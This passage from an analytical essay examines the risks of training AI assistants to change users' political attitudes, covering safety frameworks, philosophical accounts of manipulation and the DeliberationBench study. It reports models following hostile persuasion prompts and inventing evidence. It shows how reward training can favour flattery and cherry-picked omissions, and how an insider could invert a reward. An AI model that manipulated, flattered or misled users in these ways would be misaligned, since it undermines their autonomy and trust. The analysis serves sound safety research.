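The researchers did not preregister this study either, though they reused the design and analysis plan of the one before it. More importantly, they gave the accuracy rule in a prompt, and anyone who writes the prompt can delete the rule. A developer would want to train the model to stay accurate without it. GPT-5.2's behavior suggests that this is possible. In the fourth study, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence, as they did for the other models, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21 percent of conversations. Participants who were supposed to hear the case for a theory believed it 14.0 points less afterward,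 on average. The experiment can't show what in GPT-5.2's training produced this behavior, or whether it would persist if the model were rewarded for changing minds.

### Who could redirect the skill

Many businesses build products on a developer's model and write their own system prompts, so the prompt is the easiest thing to change. In the fourth study, the three models other than GPT-5.2 followed a hostile prompt in 88 to 97 percent of conversations. The GPT-5.2 results show that a developer can make a model much harder to misuse through its system prompt.

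Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that if a model's weights (its parameters) are released or modified without permission, it may become possible to remove any safeguards trained into the model. A developer who publishes the weights of a depolarizing assistant should therefore assume that some people will use it without its safeguards.

The reward itself is in the hands of the developer's staff. The midpoint reward for a user who moves from x₀ to x₁ on the immigration scale is

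$$r = |x_0 - m| - |x_1 - m|$$

with m = 4. If someone changes m to 1, "agree completely" that the country should admit fewer immigrants, the reward favors moving everyone toward that answer. The user in the running example, who starts at 2, would now earn the assistant −2 by moving to 4 and +1 by moving to 1. Nobody would have to run new conversations, because the old survey answers are enough to recalculate every label. An accuracy reward has a similar weak point in its answer key, where someone could mark a false claim as probably true.

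Reversing the sign of a warmth reward might work less well. In best-of-k selection, the assistant would send the candidate reply with the lowest predicted warmth, but the coldest of 12 replies from a polite assistant is probably just tactless. Reinforcement learning could find worse replies, but a reward model trained only on friendly conversations may predict poorly what inflames people.

Developers' protections against misuse by their own staff vary. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough for now against insider misuse of the dangerous capabilities it tracks, including manipulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends controls that even the chief executive could not get around, but only once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

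### How much risk would training add?

Since existing models can already change minds in harmful directions, only part of the harm from a redirected assistant counts against civic training. Let p be the probability that someone redirects the assistant and N the number of people they reach. Let E₁ be the assistant's harmful effect on each person, and E₀ the effect that the same propagandist could have had with an ordinary model and a good prompt. The expected harm that training adds is

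$$p\,N\,(E_1 - E_0)$$

If an ordinary model can make people 10 degrees colder toward the other party and the redirected assistant can make them 11 degrees colder, training added 1 degree. If training also taught the assistant to refuse hostile instructions, the difference could be negative.

Google reasons similarly about releasing its models. If other public models are equally capable and have few protections, it considers its own release likely to add little risk. But every developer can make this argument at the same time. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant catastrophic risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. A developer of a civic assistant could make the same promise about manipulation risks.

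The formula also leaves out the survey data and the reward model that the developer would produce. If either leaked, a propagandist could use it to make another assistant more persuasive, including one with no safeguards. This probably adds more risk than the assistant itself does, because ordinary training does not produce such a tool.

The civic benefit also depends on the training target. Extra warmth toward the other party fades quickly and may do little for American democracy, so even a modest added risk could outweigh it. Corrections of false beliefs last longer, and a model that learns to make them with accurate evidence may be harder to misuse. The dual-use argument is therefore much stronger against rewarding warmth or movement toward the midpoint than against rewarding accuracy.

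### An experiment that could decide

To test whether the skill carries over, researchers could train one copy of a model to make people warmer toward an opposing group, leave another copy as it was, and then tell both to make people colder. Let C be a copy's warming effect when told to warm people and H its cooling effect when told to do the opposite. The share of the gain that carries over is

$$T = \frac{H_{\text{trained}} - H_{\text{untrained}}}{C_{\text{trained}} - C_{\text{untrained}}}$$

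Suppose training raises the warming effect from 5 degrees to 8 and the cooling effect from 6 to 7.5. Then T is 0.5, meaning that half of the gain in warming carried over to cooling. If thermometer ratings varied as much as they did in the synthetic contact experiment, researchers would need about 3,100 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that 1.5-degree difference in cooling. They could use invented political parties in an imaginary country to avoid making participants angrier at real people.

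Testing an untrained copy with the best hostile prompt the researchers can write would also be useful. If it did as much damage as the trained copy, the civic training would have added little risk, even with a high T. A copy trained on accuracy, with a penalty for false claims, would show whether this training carries over less. The researchers should also record how often each copy agrees to follow the hostile prompt, because a very persuasive model that nearly always refuses is less dangerous than a mediocre persuader that never refuses.

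Google DeepMind (2026) uses randomized experiments with people to measure how often a model attempts manipulation and how well the manipulation works. The experiments compare models that are explicitly instructed to manipulate with models that are not. Running the uninstructed version before and after civic training would show whether the assistant had become more manipulative without being told to.

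### Developers' rules on harmful manipulation

AI developers use safety frameworks to describe how they assess and limit severe risks. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that a developer always assesses, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. It describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" in large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

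Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. In the April 2026 version, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. Google calls the level exploratory. It recommends protecting such a model's weights against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It does not recommend the strictest security, because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

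OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, in April 2025. It said it would instead rely on its published rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research organization RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might no longer regard persuasion as a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that persuasion was not even among the categories OpenAI had marked for further research.

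OpenAI again lists harmful manipulation as a risk in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Unlike the other three risks in the document, manipulation has no capability tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

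Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for persuasion and includes manipulation only as something a misaligned model might do. When Anthropic announced a separate compliance framework in December 2025, it did not mention harmful manipulation in its summary, but it now lists it among the risks the framework covers. The company also tests how its models respond to election misuse. In one test with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600.

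Most of these measures target outsiders who misuse a model. Monitoring for influence operations could catch a campaign that redirected a depolarizing assistant, but it would not stop the developer from choosing attitude change as the reward. Google's capability level comes closer to addressing that choice, since a model's power to change beliefs counts toward it even if the developer trained that power for a good cause. Google also considers a new assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities. A developer who trained on attitude change would have reason to test for manipulation after every successful round, because the model would have become better at changing what people think or feel.

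## When deliberate depolarization is manipulation

Even if no outsider misuses a depolarizing assistant, a well-meaning developer could unknowingly train it to manipulate people. Whether that has happened depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about.

### What counts as manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, last revised March 2026), surveys the main accounts of what manipulation is. A common one is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers only influence that works without any deliberation, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. That would exclude guilt trips and hardly anything an assistant writes would count. A looser reading covers every influence that isn't strictly rational, including dressing up for a job interview. Some philosophers prefer a definition in between.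 Massimo Renzo, for example, describes manipulation as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. This definition suits chatbots best, since they nearly always influence people through what those people read and think about.

On the trickery account, a manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind. This may be a false belief, but Noggle's 1996 version also includes emotions that don't fit the situation and attention to things that matter little for the choice. Philosophers disagree about whose standard decides what is faulty. A developer who sincerely thinks users should feel warmer toward the other party isn't tricking anyone by the manipulator's own standard, but may still be by an objective one. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects the trickery account but calls it the most influential one.

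*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, in a way the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily discover. Rational persuasion and coercion are open by comparison.

But manipulation isn't always hidden, as Klenk points out in *(Online) Manipulation*. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip. Nothing about his tactic is secret. Klenk proposes instead that manipulators are careless, in that they want a result and don't care whether their method gives the other person a good reason for it.

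El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulation by AI systems in a way that combines several of these ideas. A model's output is manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce people's beliefs, preferences or behavior by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. The definition depends on the output's likely effects, so applying it doesn't require establishing what a model intends. They also distinguish process harm, which manipulation does to a person's autonomy whatever the result, from outcome harm, such as a bad decision. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm but not process harm.

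### Four conversations

Suppose the user in the running example suspects officials of hiding most immigrant arrivals and asks the assistant to challenge that suspicion. On another day, the user asks only how many immigrants arrived last year. The assistant drafts 12 accurate replies and sends the one it predicts will make the user feel warmest toward the other party. Besides the figure, that reply includes a touching story about one of the party's politicians helping an immigrant family.

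Later the user asks what the other party has done about the shortage of immigration judges. The assistant lists three real measures and leaves out the party's vote against funding more judges, because that vote makes people angry. In a final example, an assistant opens every political conversation by saying that it hopes to reduce hostility between the parties.

| Conversation | Does it subvert reasoning? | Is it trickery? | Is it hidden influence? |
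|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for a challenge | No, if evidence does the work | No, if the arguments are sound | No |
| Reply chosen for warmth | Yes, if the story distorts the user's judgment | Yes, if the story creates an unfitting feeling | Yes, if it exploits a weakness |
| Inflammatory fact left out | Yes, if the fact bears on the question | Yes, if it leaves a false impression | Probably |
| Aim announced | Depends on the methods | Depends on the methods | The aim isn't hidden, but the methods may be |

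Depolarization is easiest to defend when users have asked to have their views challenged, though even then they have asked for arguments and might get something else. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiments and warn that measured belief change may partly reflect deference to a machine's authority, though they don't estimate how much. The later finding that conversations without evidence worked much less well suggests that deference is not the main cause.

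The reply chosen for warmth is harder to judge because every sentence in it is true. The user reasonably assumes that the whole reply is meant to answer the question, but the story was included because a reward model predicted its effect on feelings. On Susser and colleagues' account, the story must also exploit a weakness to count as manipulation. People's readiness to judge a party by one vivid example may be that weakness. If the assistant had instead added a relevant statistic about the party's immigration record, the user would have less reason to complain. On Klenk's account, choosing either the story or the statistic is careless, because the system selected only for predicted warmth and would have sent a bad reason just as readily.

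Accurate sentences aren't enough, because the omission may lead a user who reasons well from the three measures to conclude that the party supports hiring more judges. El-Sayed and colleagues classify this as cherry-picking, which can direct attention away from more important facts. They rate the broader category that includes cherry-picking as carrying an intermediate risk of process harm, below outright deception.

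An assistant has to leave out most facts, but a developer can't use this to justify leaving out a relevant one *because* it would make the user angry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good response to this kind of defense. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door on the way to the interview.

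Announcing the aim helps most if manipulation is understood as hidden influence. According to Susser and colleagues, people who know that someone is trying to influence them can take that into account when they decide. But an assistant could announce its aim and then openly guilt-trip the user by saying that decent people don't talk about their neighbors that way. The user also can't learn from the announcement which sentence the assistant chose for its effect or which fact it left out.

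In Walter's second experiment, the human persuaders had to hide their goal but were told not to lie. Their partners expected a civil discussion with someone who disagreed. On accounts that focus on disguised intentions, this comes close to manipulation even if every argument was sound. Researchers sometimes have to conceal an aim to measure an effect, but a developer serving the public doesn't have that excuse.

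### How a well-meant reward selects for manipulation

The designers of a depolarizing assistant may want it to use only good arguments. An outcome reward doesn't include that wish. Let s be the change in a user's attitude after a reply. Part of it, e, comes from the user weighing relevant reasons, and the rest, m, comes from everything else:

$$s = e + m$$

A polite tone belongs in m and is not manipulation, but flattery, guilt, misplaced trust and the effects of a missing fact belong there too. A reward based on s is the same for a degree of warmth from any of these sources.

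Suppose one reply corrects an exaggerated belief about the other party and warms the user toward that party by 4 degrees. Another makes the same correction less clearly, which warms the user by 3 degrees, and adds 3 more by flattering the user as unusually fair-minded. Training favors the second reply because its total is 6 degrees. If the assistant flatters a user by chance, the reward will make flattery more common, even if nobody intended it or thought of it.

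The pressure also increases as the assistant runs out of relevant evidence to present, because e can't grow much further and any additional reward has to come from m. This matters most for a warmth reward, which has no natural stopping point. But even under a calibration reward, the assistant can gain by using other means on a user who remains unconvinced by good evidence.

The argument assumes that manipulative methods work at least some of the time and that the assistant will find them, so it does not prove that every assistant trained this way will become manipulative. Evidence seems to cause most of the change in conspiracy beliefs, so training may push the assistant only modestly toward other methods there. The risk is probably greater for warmth toward political opponents, because evidence can't settle how warmly someone should feel. Training models to persuade a simulated juror has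 already produced some that invent evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a system that tests versions of a website and keeps whichever ones increase some behavior. The system might end up using influences that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some readers will object that an algorithm can't manipulate anyone because it has no intentions, and some philosophers would call this manipulation only in a loose sense. Others would blame the designers for taking too little care to prevent it. The choice between these descriptions makes little difference to the user, but the second is more uncomfortable for the developer, because anyone who understands how the reward works and trains on it without safeguards has been careless.

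### Rules, consent, disclosure and endorsement

The most obvious safeguard is to restrict how a model may persuade. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest prompting models to avoid specific manipulative tactics, having testers try to provoke those tactics, and training classifiers to detect them. A developer could then reduce the model's reward for every tactic a classifier finds. But the researchers' list is deliberately incomplete, and rewarding attitude change would still reinforce any unlisted tactics that worked. Banning all emotional appeals would go too far, because asking someone to imagine how an opponent feels may be a good moral argument.

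A classifier given only the reply also can't detect why the assistant chose it. The touching story about the politician would be harmless if the user had asked for such a story. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while shaming the client's body.

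Consent looks more promising, since people pay coaches to change them. A user could choose a setting such as "challenge my political beliefs", which would cover requests like the one about hidden arrivals, but not obviously flattery or selective omission. Users may also change their minds after consenting. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. It isn't clear which instruction the assistant should follow. The problem gets worse if the assistant helped change her mind, because any new consent may then result from its influence.

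Disclosing the aim is easy, and it did not obviously weaken the effect in the conspiracy experiments. That is reassuring if people were responding to evidence, but it also means a notice may do little to protect them when the evidence is poor. No experiment has yet established how much protection a notice gives. A developer could disclose more than the aim, for instance by telling users that the assistant chose a story for its expected effect on their feelings. Few assistants would produce much warmth after saying so, which suggests that the method relied on concealment.

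The most ambitious safeguard is to reward only changes that the user would endorse on reflection. A developer could ask people a month later whether they were glad their opinion had changed, but people often approve of their new opinions however they acquired them, so the answers would prove little. The developer could instead predict what users would endorse if they were fully informed and free of the assistant's influence. The developer couldn't check this prediction with a survey, and would have to decide what good reflection looks like in order to make it.

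### Removing the incentive to change attitudes

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing an AI agent's incentive to influence people instead of banning particular methods of influence. They call part of the world "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. They suggest a person's political beliefs as one example.

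They analyze incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. An outcome reward creates this chain:

$$\text{reply} \rightarrow \text{user's attitude} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over the attitude if it could change its reward by controlling the attitude separately from its other effects. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the system's choice, through the attitude, to the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome, under the paper's formal definition, only if such a chain runs through that outcome. Training an assistant on an outcome reward creates this chain by design.

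A path-specific objective cuts the chain. In simplified notation, ordinary training chooses the reply a that maximizes

$$E[\,R(a, Z_a)\,]$$

where R is the reward and Z_a is the attitude the user would have after that reply. The path-specific version maximizes

$$E[\,R(a, Z_{\bar a})\,]$$

where Z_ā is the attitude the user would have had after some default reply ā. The assistant still gets credit for everything else the reply does, but the calculation holds the user's attitude where the default reply would have left it.

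Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream before it melts and 1 for arriving late. A person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. The path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way round, even though its designers wrote no rule against pushing. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

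For an assistant, the equivalent of the river might be partisan anger. Suppose one reply is worth 7 points for usefulness. A second is worth 6, but it also makes the user angrier at the other party, which brings them back for more conversations and adds 3 points for engagement. Under ordinary training, the second reply scores higher, 9 to 7. If the developer holds the user's anger at its default level, the 3 points disappear and the first reply scores higher, 7 to 6.

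The method doesn't work with a reward for depolarization, however, because it removes the incentive to change attitudes, which is the incentive that reward is meant to create. If the reward depends only on the user's attitude, holding that attitude constant gives every reply the same score, and the assistant has nothing to learn from.

The objective could count attitude change that comes through evidence and ignore change that comes through charm. Developers would then have to estimate what users would have thought if they had received this reply's evidence with the default reply's charm. That is hard if charm also makes people read the evidence more carefully, because charm would then affect attitudes partly through the evidence, which the developer wants to count, and partly on its own, which the developer wants to ignore. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proof that experiments alone can't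 identify a path-specific effect with that structure. Developers could estimate it in a simulation, but the estimate would be only as good as the simulated users.

A system can still influence users when its training gives it no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific training, which removes that incentive, in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if whatever it is meant to protect is stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already meet influences from many directions. That reason applies less to someone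 who gets most of their political information from one assistant.

The developer must also decide which attitudes are delicate. Warmth toward a party and opinions on immigration policy seem to qualify, but a belief about how many immigrants arrived last year can be right or wrong. Treating that belief as delicate would protect users from pressure, but it would also give the assistant no incentive to make sure they understood the figure.

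### When the user's own standards change

Carroll and colleagues study a deeper problem, in which influence changes the standard a person uses to judge that influence. In their model, a person's cognitive state θ includes their beliefs, preferences and emotions. A person in state θ assigns a reward R_θ to each AI action, and those actions can change θ.

Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one is worth −100 by his present standards. But it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later theory would be worth +100 to him. If doing nothing is worth 0, three rounds of theories give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him. A system that considers only his final judgment will convert him even if it has a single round.

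Carroll and colleagues also observe that a different story with the same mathematics could make the influence seem desirable. The numbers would be the same if Bob started as a contented conspiracy theorist and the assistant talked him out of it. Anyone who objects to the first conversion and welcomes the second is relying on something outside the model, such as which beliefs are true or whether the assistant used good evidence.

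They compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgment the objective uses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to win people over early and collect their approval later |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | It can lock in views they would have outgrown |
| What theirs would have been without the AI | It gives up on improving on that, and unwanted influence can remain |
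| The person's at each moment, with no influence on how they change | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One standard that the developer treats as correct | The developer has to choose it |
| Every standard the person could come to hold | Doing nothing may be the only option |

A reward for warmth is cruder than any of these because it ignores whether the user, at any point, welcomes the change. Asking users afterward would move it to the second row. Measuring the attitude a month later wouldn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues explain that a longer horizon reveals delayed harms, such as lost trust, but also rewards slower kinds of influence. An assistant judged after a month could earn more reward by gradually making a user dependent on its opinion.

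The last row is the most cautious. It permits a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having no AI:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here EU_θ is the expected reward by the standards of state θ, π is the AI's policy and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The present Bob vetoes any conversion. The requested challenge has a better chance of passing, since the user wanted it beforehand and may be glad of it afterward. But a strict reading gives a veto to every state the user could reach, including one where they resent having asked.

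A more workable test might require the user's approval before the conversation and their endorsement some time after it. This would approximate Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that models should let people evaluate changes in their own preferences directly. The test would rule out replies secretly chosen for warmth, but it would also rule out helping someone who is badly wrong and doesn't want to hear it.

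### The case for correcting people anyway

Epistemic paternalism means improving people's beliefs for their own good without asking them. The strongest case for it begins with someone whose false belief defeats their own purposes. Suppose a user wants their vote to count, but plans to stay home because they believe officials throw away most mail ballots. Respecting the user's autonomy can hardly mean leaving that belief alone, since it keeps them from a goal they have already chosen.

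Staying silent can also be wrong. The philosopher Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as an excess of influence. The opposite vice, in her account, is withholding useful advice or not trying to stop a guest from driving home drunk. The paternalist can add that an assistant always has to put some fact first, so it might as well choose the one that leaves people better informed. Polarization also harms people other than the user. Walter cites research linking it to distorted household finances and weaker trust in democratic institutions.

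So far this justifies volunteering an accurate correction, which isn't manipulation on any of the accounts above. A bolder paternalist would also defend manipulation when honest methods fail. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. A common view is that there is always or nearly always a moral reason against it, which stronger reasons can outweigh. Noggle imagines someone who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates them into staying away may be doing the right thing, although an honest method would have been better.

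That friend is defending a decision the person has already made, but a user may never have decided to feel warmer toward the other party. Renzo objects to paternalistic manipulation even when it serves the person's own goals, because it denies them the freedom to choose whether and how to pursue those goals. American evidence also suggests that the benefits of extra warmth are small and brief, so there is little to outweigh this objection. Correcting false beliefs does more good, but models can do that about as well by informing people, which leaves little need for manipulation.

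The hardest case is a user who rejects all the evidence about the ballots and would vote only if the assistant flattered them. The paternalist has a real argument for flattery in that one conversation. That argument is much weaker for rewarding flattery in training, because training would teach the assistant to flatter every kind of user who responds to flattery, including those whom the evidence alone would have convinced.

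## Who may choose civic attitude targets

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to make users less hostile to the opposing party, using only sound arguments and no manipulation. Millions of people would still be talking with a system trained to change how they feel about politics, and many of them would not consent to that if asked.

Legitimacy is the standing to impose a choice on people who disagree with it, whether or not the choice is good. An elected town council can legitimately set a foolish speed limit, but a resident who puts up a sign with a more sensible limit has no such standing, even if the new sign prevents accidents.

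Whoever chooses a warmth target needs much more legitimacy than whoever chooses an accuracy target, because a user who objects to a warmth target can't check it against a factual record. Choosing an accuracy target still requires some legitimacy, since someone has to pick which false beliefs to correct.

### Developers and governments

The best case for letting developers choose is that they can't avoid choosing. They already pick the rewards that shape their assistants, they understand the models, and they can publish their aims. OpenAI does this in its *Model Spec* (2025), a long document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, public input led to some of the changes made in September 2025. Users who dislike a company's choices can also switch to a competitor.

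But nobody elected these companies, and publishing a rule doesn't give anyone a vote on it. Switching assistants is also a weak remedy, because people who switch still live among voters whom the assistant influences.

Developers also have interests of their own. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany raises a possible conflict between Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic and its commitment to a trustworthy information environment, for example when a user asks how Claude compares with its competitors. A company facing regulation would have a similar conflict over any target that affected opinions about regulation.

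Elected governments have a standing to choose these targets that companies lack, because voters can remove them and courts can overrule them. The main objection to letting governments choose is that they have a stake in what citizens think of them. Even an evenhanded warmth target could help the party in power by making opposition voters less angry with it shortly before an election.

Government rules on AI neutrality can also be politically slanted. The American executive order that requires federal agencies to buy ideologically neutral models is called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Its requirements apply to every ideology, but its title names only one side's ideology, and a later administration could reverse the emphasis. Governments therefore have a much stronger claim to forbid certain targets, such as a secret partisan one, than to decide how citizens should feel.

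### Users

Users have the best claim to decide whether an assistant should try to change their attitudes. Someone who asks an assistant to challenge their view of immigration has given it permission that no company or ministry could give for them.

Users who choose nothing still need a default, and the most hostile partisans are probably the least likely to switch on a setting meant to make them less hostile. Many might choose the opposite, since people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were happiest with a chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion. A user's hostility also affects neighbors and fellow voters, who have no say in that user's settings. And consent may not cover every method an assistant uses to change a user's mind.

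### A representative public

The last candidate is a sample of ordinary citizens who have had time to think. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. In such a poll, organizers survey a random, representative sample on a set of proposals. They then give participants balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the proposals in small groups, let them question competing experts, and survey them again.

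Such a group resembles the public, has no product to sell and doesn't face reelection. Its members are better informed than most voters and have heard from people who disagree with them. The main objection is that the rest of the public hasn't been through the same process. Few voters will have heard of the event, and none of them chose the participants. The group's conclusions are good evidence of what the public might think after reflection, but that doesn't obviously oblige anyone to accept them.

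Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, avoid part of this problem by using deliberative polls to judge an assistant's influence rather than to issue instructions. They compare how people's opinions change after talking with an AI model to the changes seen in earlier polls on the same proposals. They argue that people who disagree about taxes can still agree on whether deliberation is a fair way to change someone's mind about taxes.

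They chose deliberation because they think it reduces three worries about AI influence. The first is political bias, but talking with people who disagree isn't associated with either party. The second is influence unrelated to the truth, but participants in deliberative polls measurably learn about the issues. The third is loss of autonomy, but participants who change their minds do so mainly for reasons they accept.

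In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt also explain why they don't simply want assistants to leave opinions alone. A model rewarded for keeping users' views the same might stop people from changing their minds even when they want to.

### What DeliberationBench found

The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American polls.

| Deliberative Poll | Year | Participants | Subjects |
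|---|---:|---:|---|
| America in One Room | 2019 | 523 | Taxes and benefits |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy | 2021 | 962 | Fossil fuels and alternative energy |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform | 2022 | 582 | Ranked choice voting and rules for voters |
| Meta Community Forum | 2023 | 393 | How AI chatbots should behave |

Hewitt and colleagues then recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Each participant had a 75 percent chance of discussing the topic with the model. The others talked with it about travel. Instructions to the discussion group encouraged people to explore their own views. The only instruction to the model was not to reveal its name or maker. The discussion group's conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

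About 44 percent of the discussion group said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on the American policy questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. Some of that movement is the normal variation that occurs when people answer the same question twice.

The main result is that support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the AI conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. This association was statistically significant for both the policy questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no significant association on either set (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

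Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the issue, rather than just chatting with an AI, produced the resemblance. That is plausible, but the travel group was only about a third as large as the discussion group, so a similar association would have been harder to detect there. A significant result in one group and a nonsignificant result in the other don't by themselves show that the groups differ.

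The association also remained significant when the researchers separated participants by political party and by initial opinion, so it doesn't seem to come from one group alone. For the American policy questions, they could compare subgroups only by party, because the poll organizers had not published other breakdowns. The researchers add that noise in both the polls and their own experiment probably makes the association look weaker than it is.

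Polarization fell in the original polls but not after the AI conversations. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls, but after the AI conversations it rose by 0.11 on the policy questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The rise was significant compared with participants' earlier answers, but not compared with the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and did not detectably change after the AI conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71).

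The researchers suggest, but did not test, that assistants may tell people what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would. If so, making assistants less sycophantic might produce some of the depolarizing effect of deliberation without anyone choosing depolarization as a target.

The six models influenced opinion in similar ways, even though participants rated them quite differently. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures. So users' ratings may be a poor measure of how a model is influencing them. The similarity also weakens the argument that people can avoid one developer's influence by choosing another's assistant.

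The benchmark's coverage has gaps. More than half of its proposals are about chatbots, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, so it would not cover the question in the running example. All participants were American, and the researchers acknowledge that the experts who prepare the briefing materials can't be completely free of bias.

### Could the benchmark become a reward?

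The researchers would treat a zero or negative correlation with the polls as a warning, but they don't think a perfect correlation is the ideal. People in a different random sample might have changed their minds differently, and a good assistant might sometimes give people information that the poll's participants lacked. A model could also move users in the same direction as the polls by giving them faulty or one-sided arguments.

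A correlation would be a particularly poor reward. In this invented example, a poll covers three proposals, and the top row shows how average support for each changed.

| | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C | Correlation with the poll |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deliberative poll | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 | |
| Assistant that matches the poll | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Assistant with five times the effect | +3.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 1 |
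| Assistant that adds a point of support to everything | +1.6 | +0.7 | +1.0 | 1 |

All three assistants get a perfect score. One persuades people far more strongly than any deliberation does, and another raises support for a proposal that the citizens liked less after deliberating together.

A developer could fix that by rewarding the assistant for matching the size of each shift. If d_j is the change in average support for proposal j in the poll and l_j is the change after talking with the assistant, the reward for J proposals would be

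$$r = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(l_j - d_j)^2$$

The matching assistant now scores 0, the strong persuader −2.4, and the one that raises support for every proposal −1. But this reward sets a target for users' attitudes on every proposal, which the benchmark was meant to avoid. If support for a carbon rule rose by 0.6 points in 2021, the assistant gets the highest reward by raising it by 0.6 points today, using any arguments that work and regardless of what anyone has learned since.

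People might accept the results of deliberation because participants heard both sides and questioned experts. An assistant that reproduces the numbers without that process lacks this justification. The numbers are also averages, but the researchers' ideal is for an assistant to influence each user as a deliberative poll would have influenced that user. No poll can show how taking part would have affected someone who wasn't there.

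Using the benchmark as an occasional check is safer. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to test each new model on simulated users and to run an experiment with people only when the simulated results are unusual. They also want to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether models improve users' knowledge and represent different views fairly. A developer could make the check harder to game by keeping some proposals secret and commissioning new polls.

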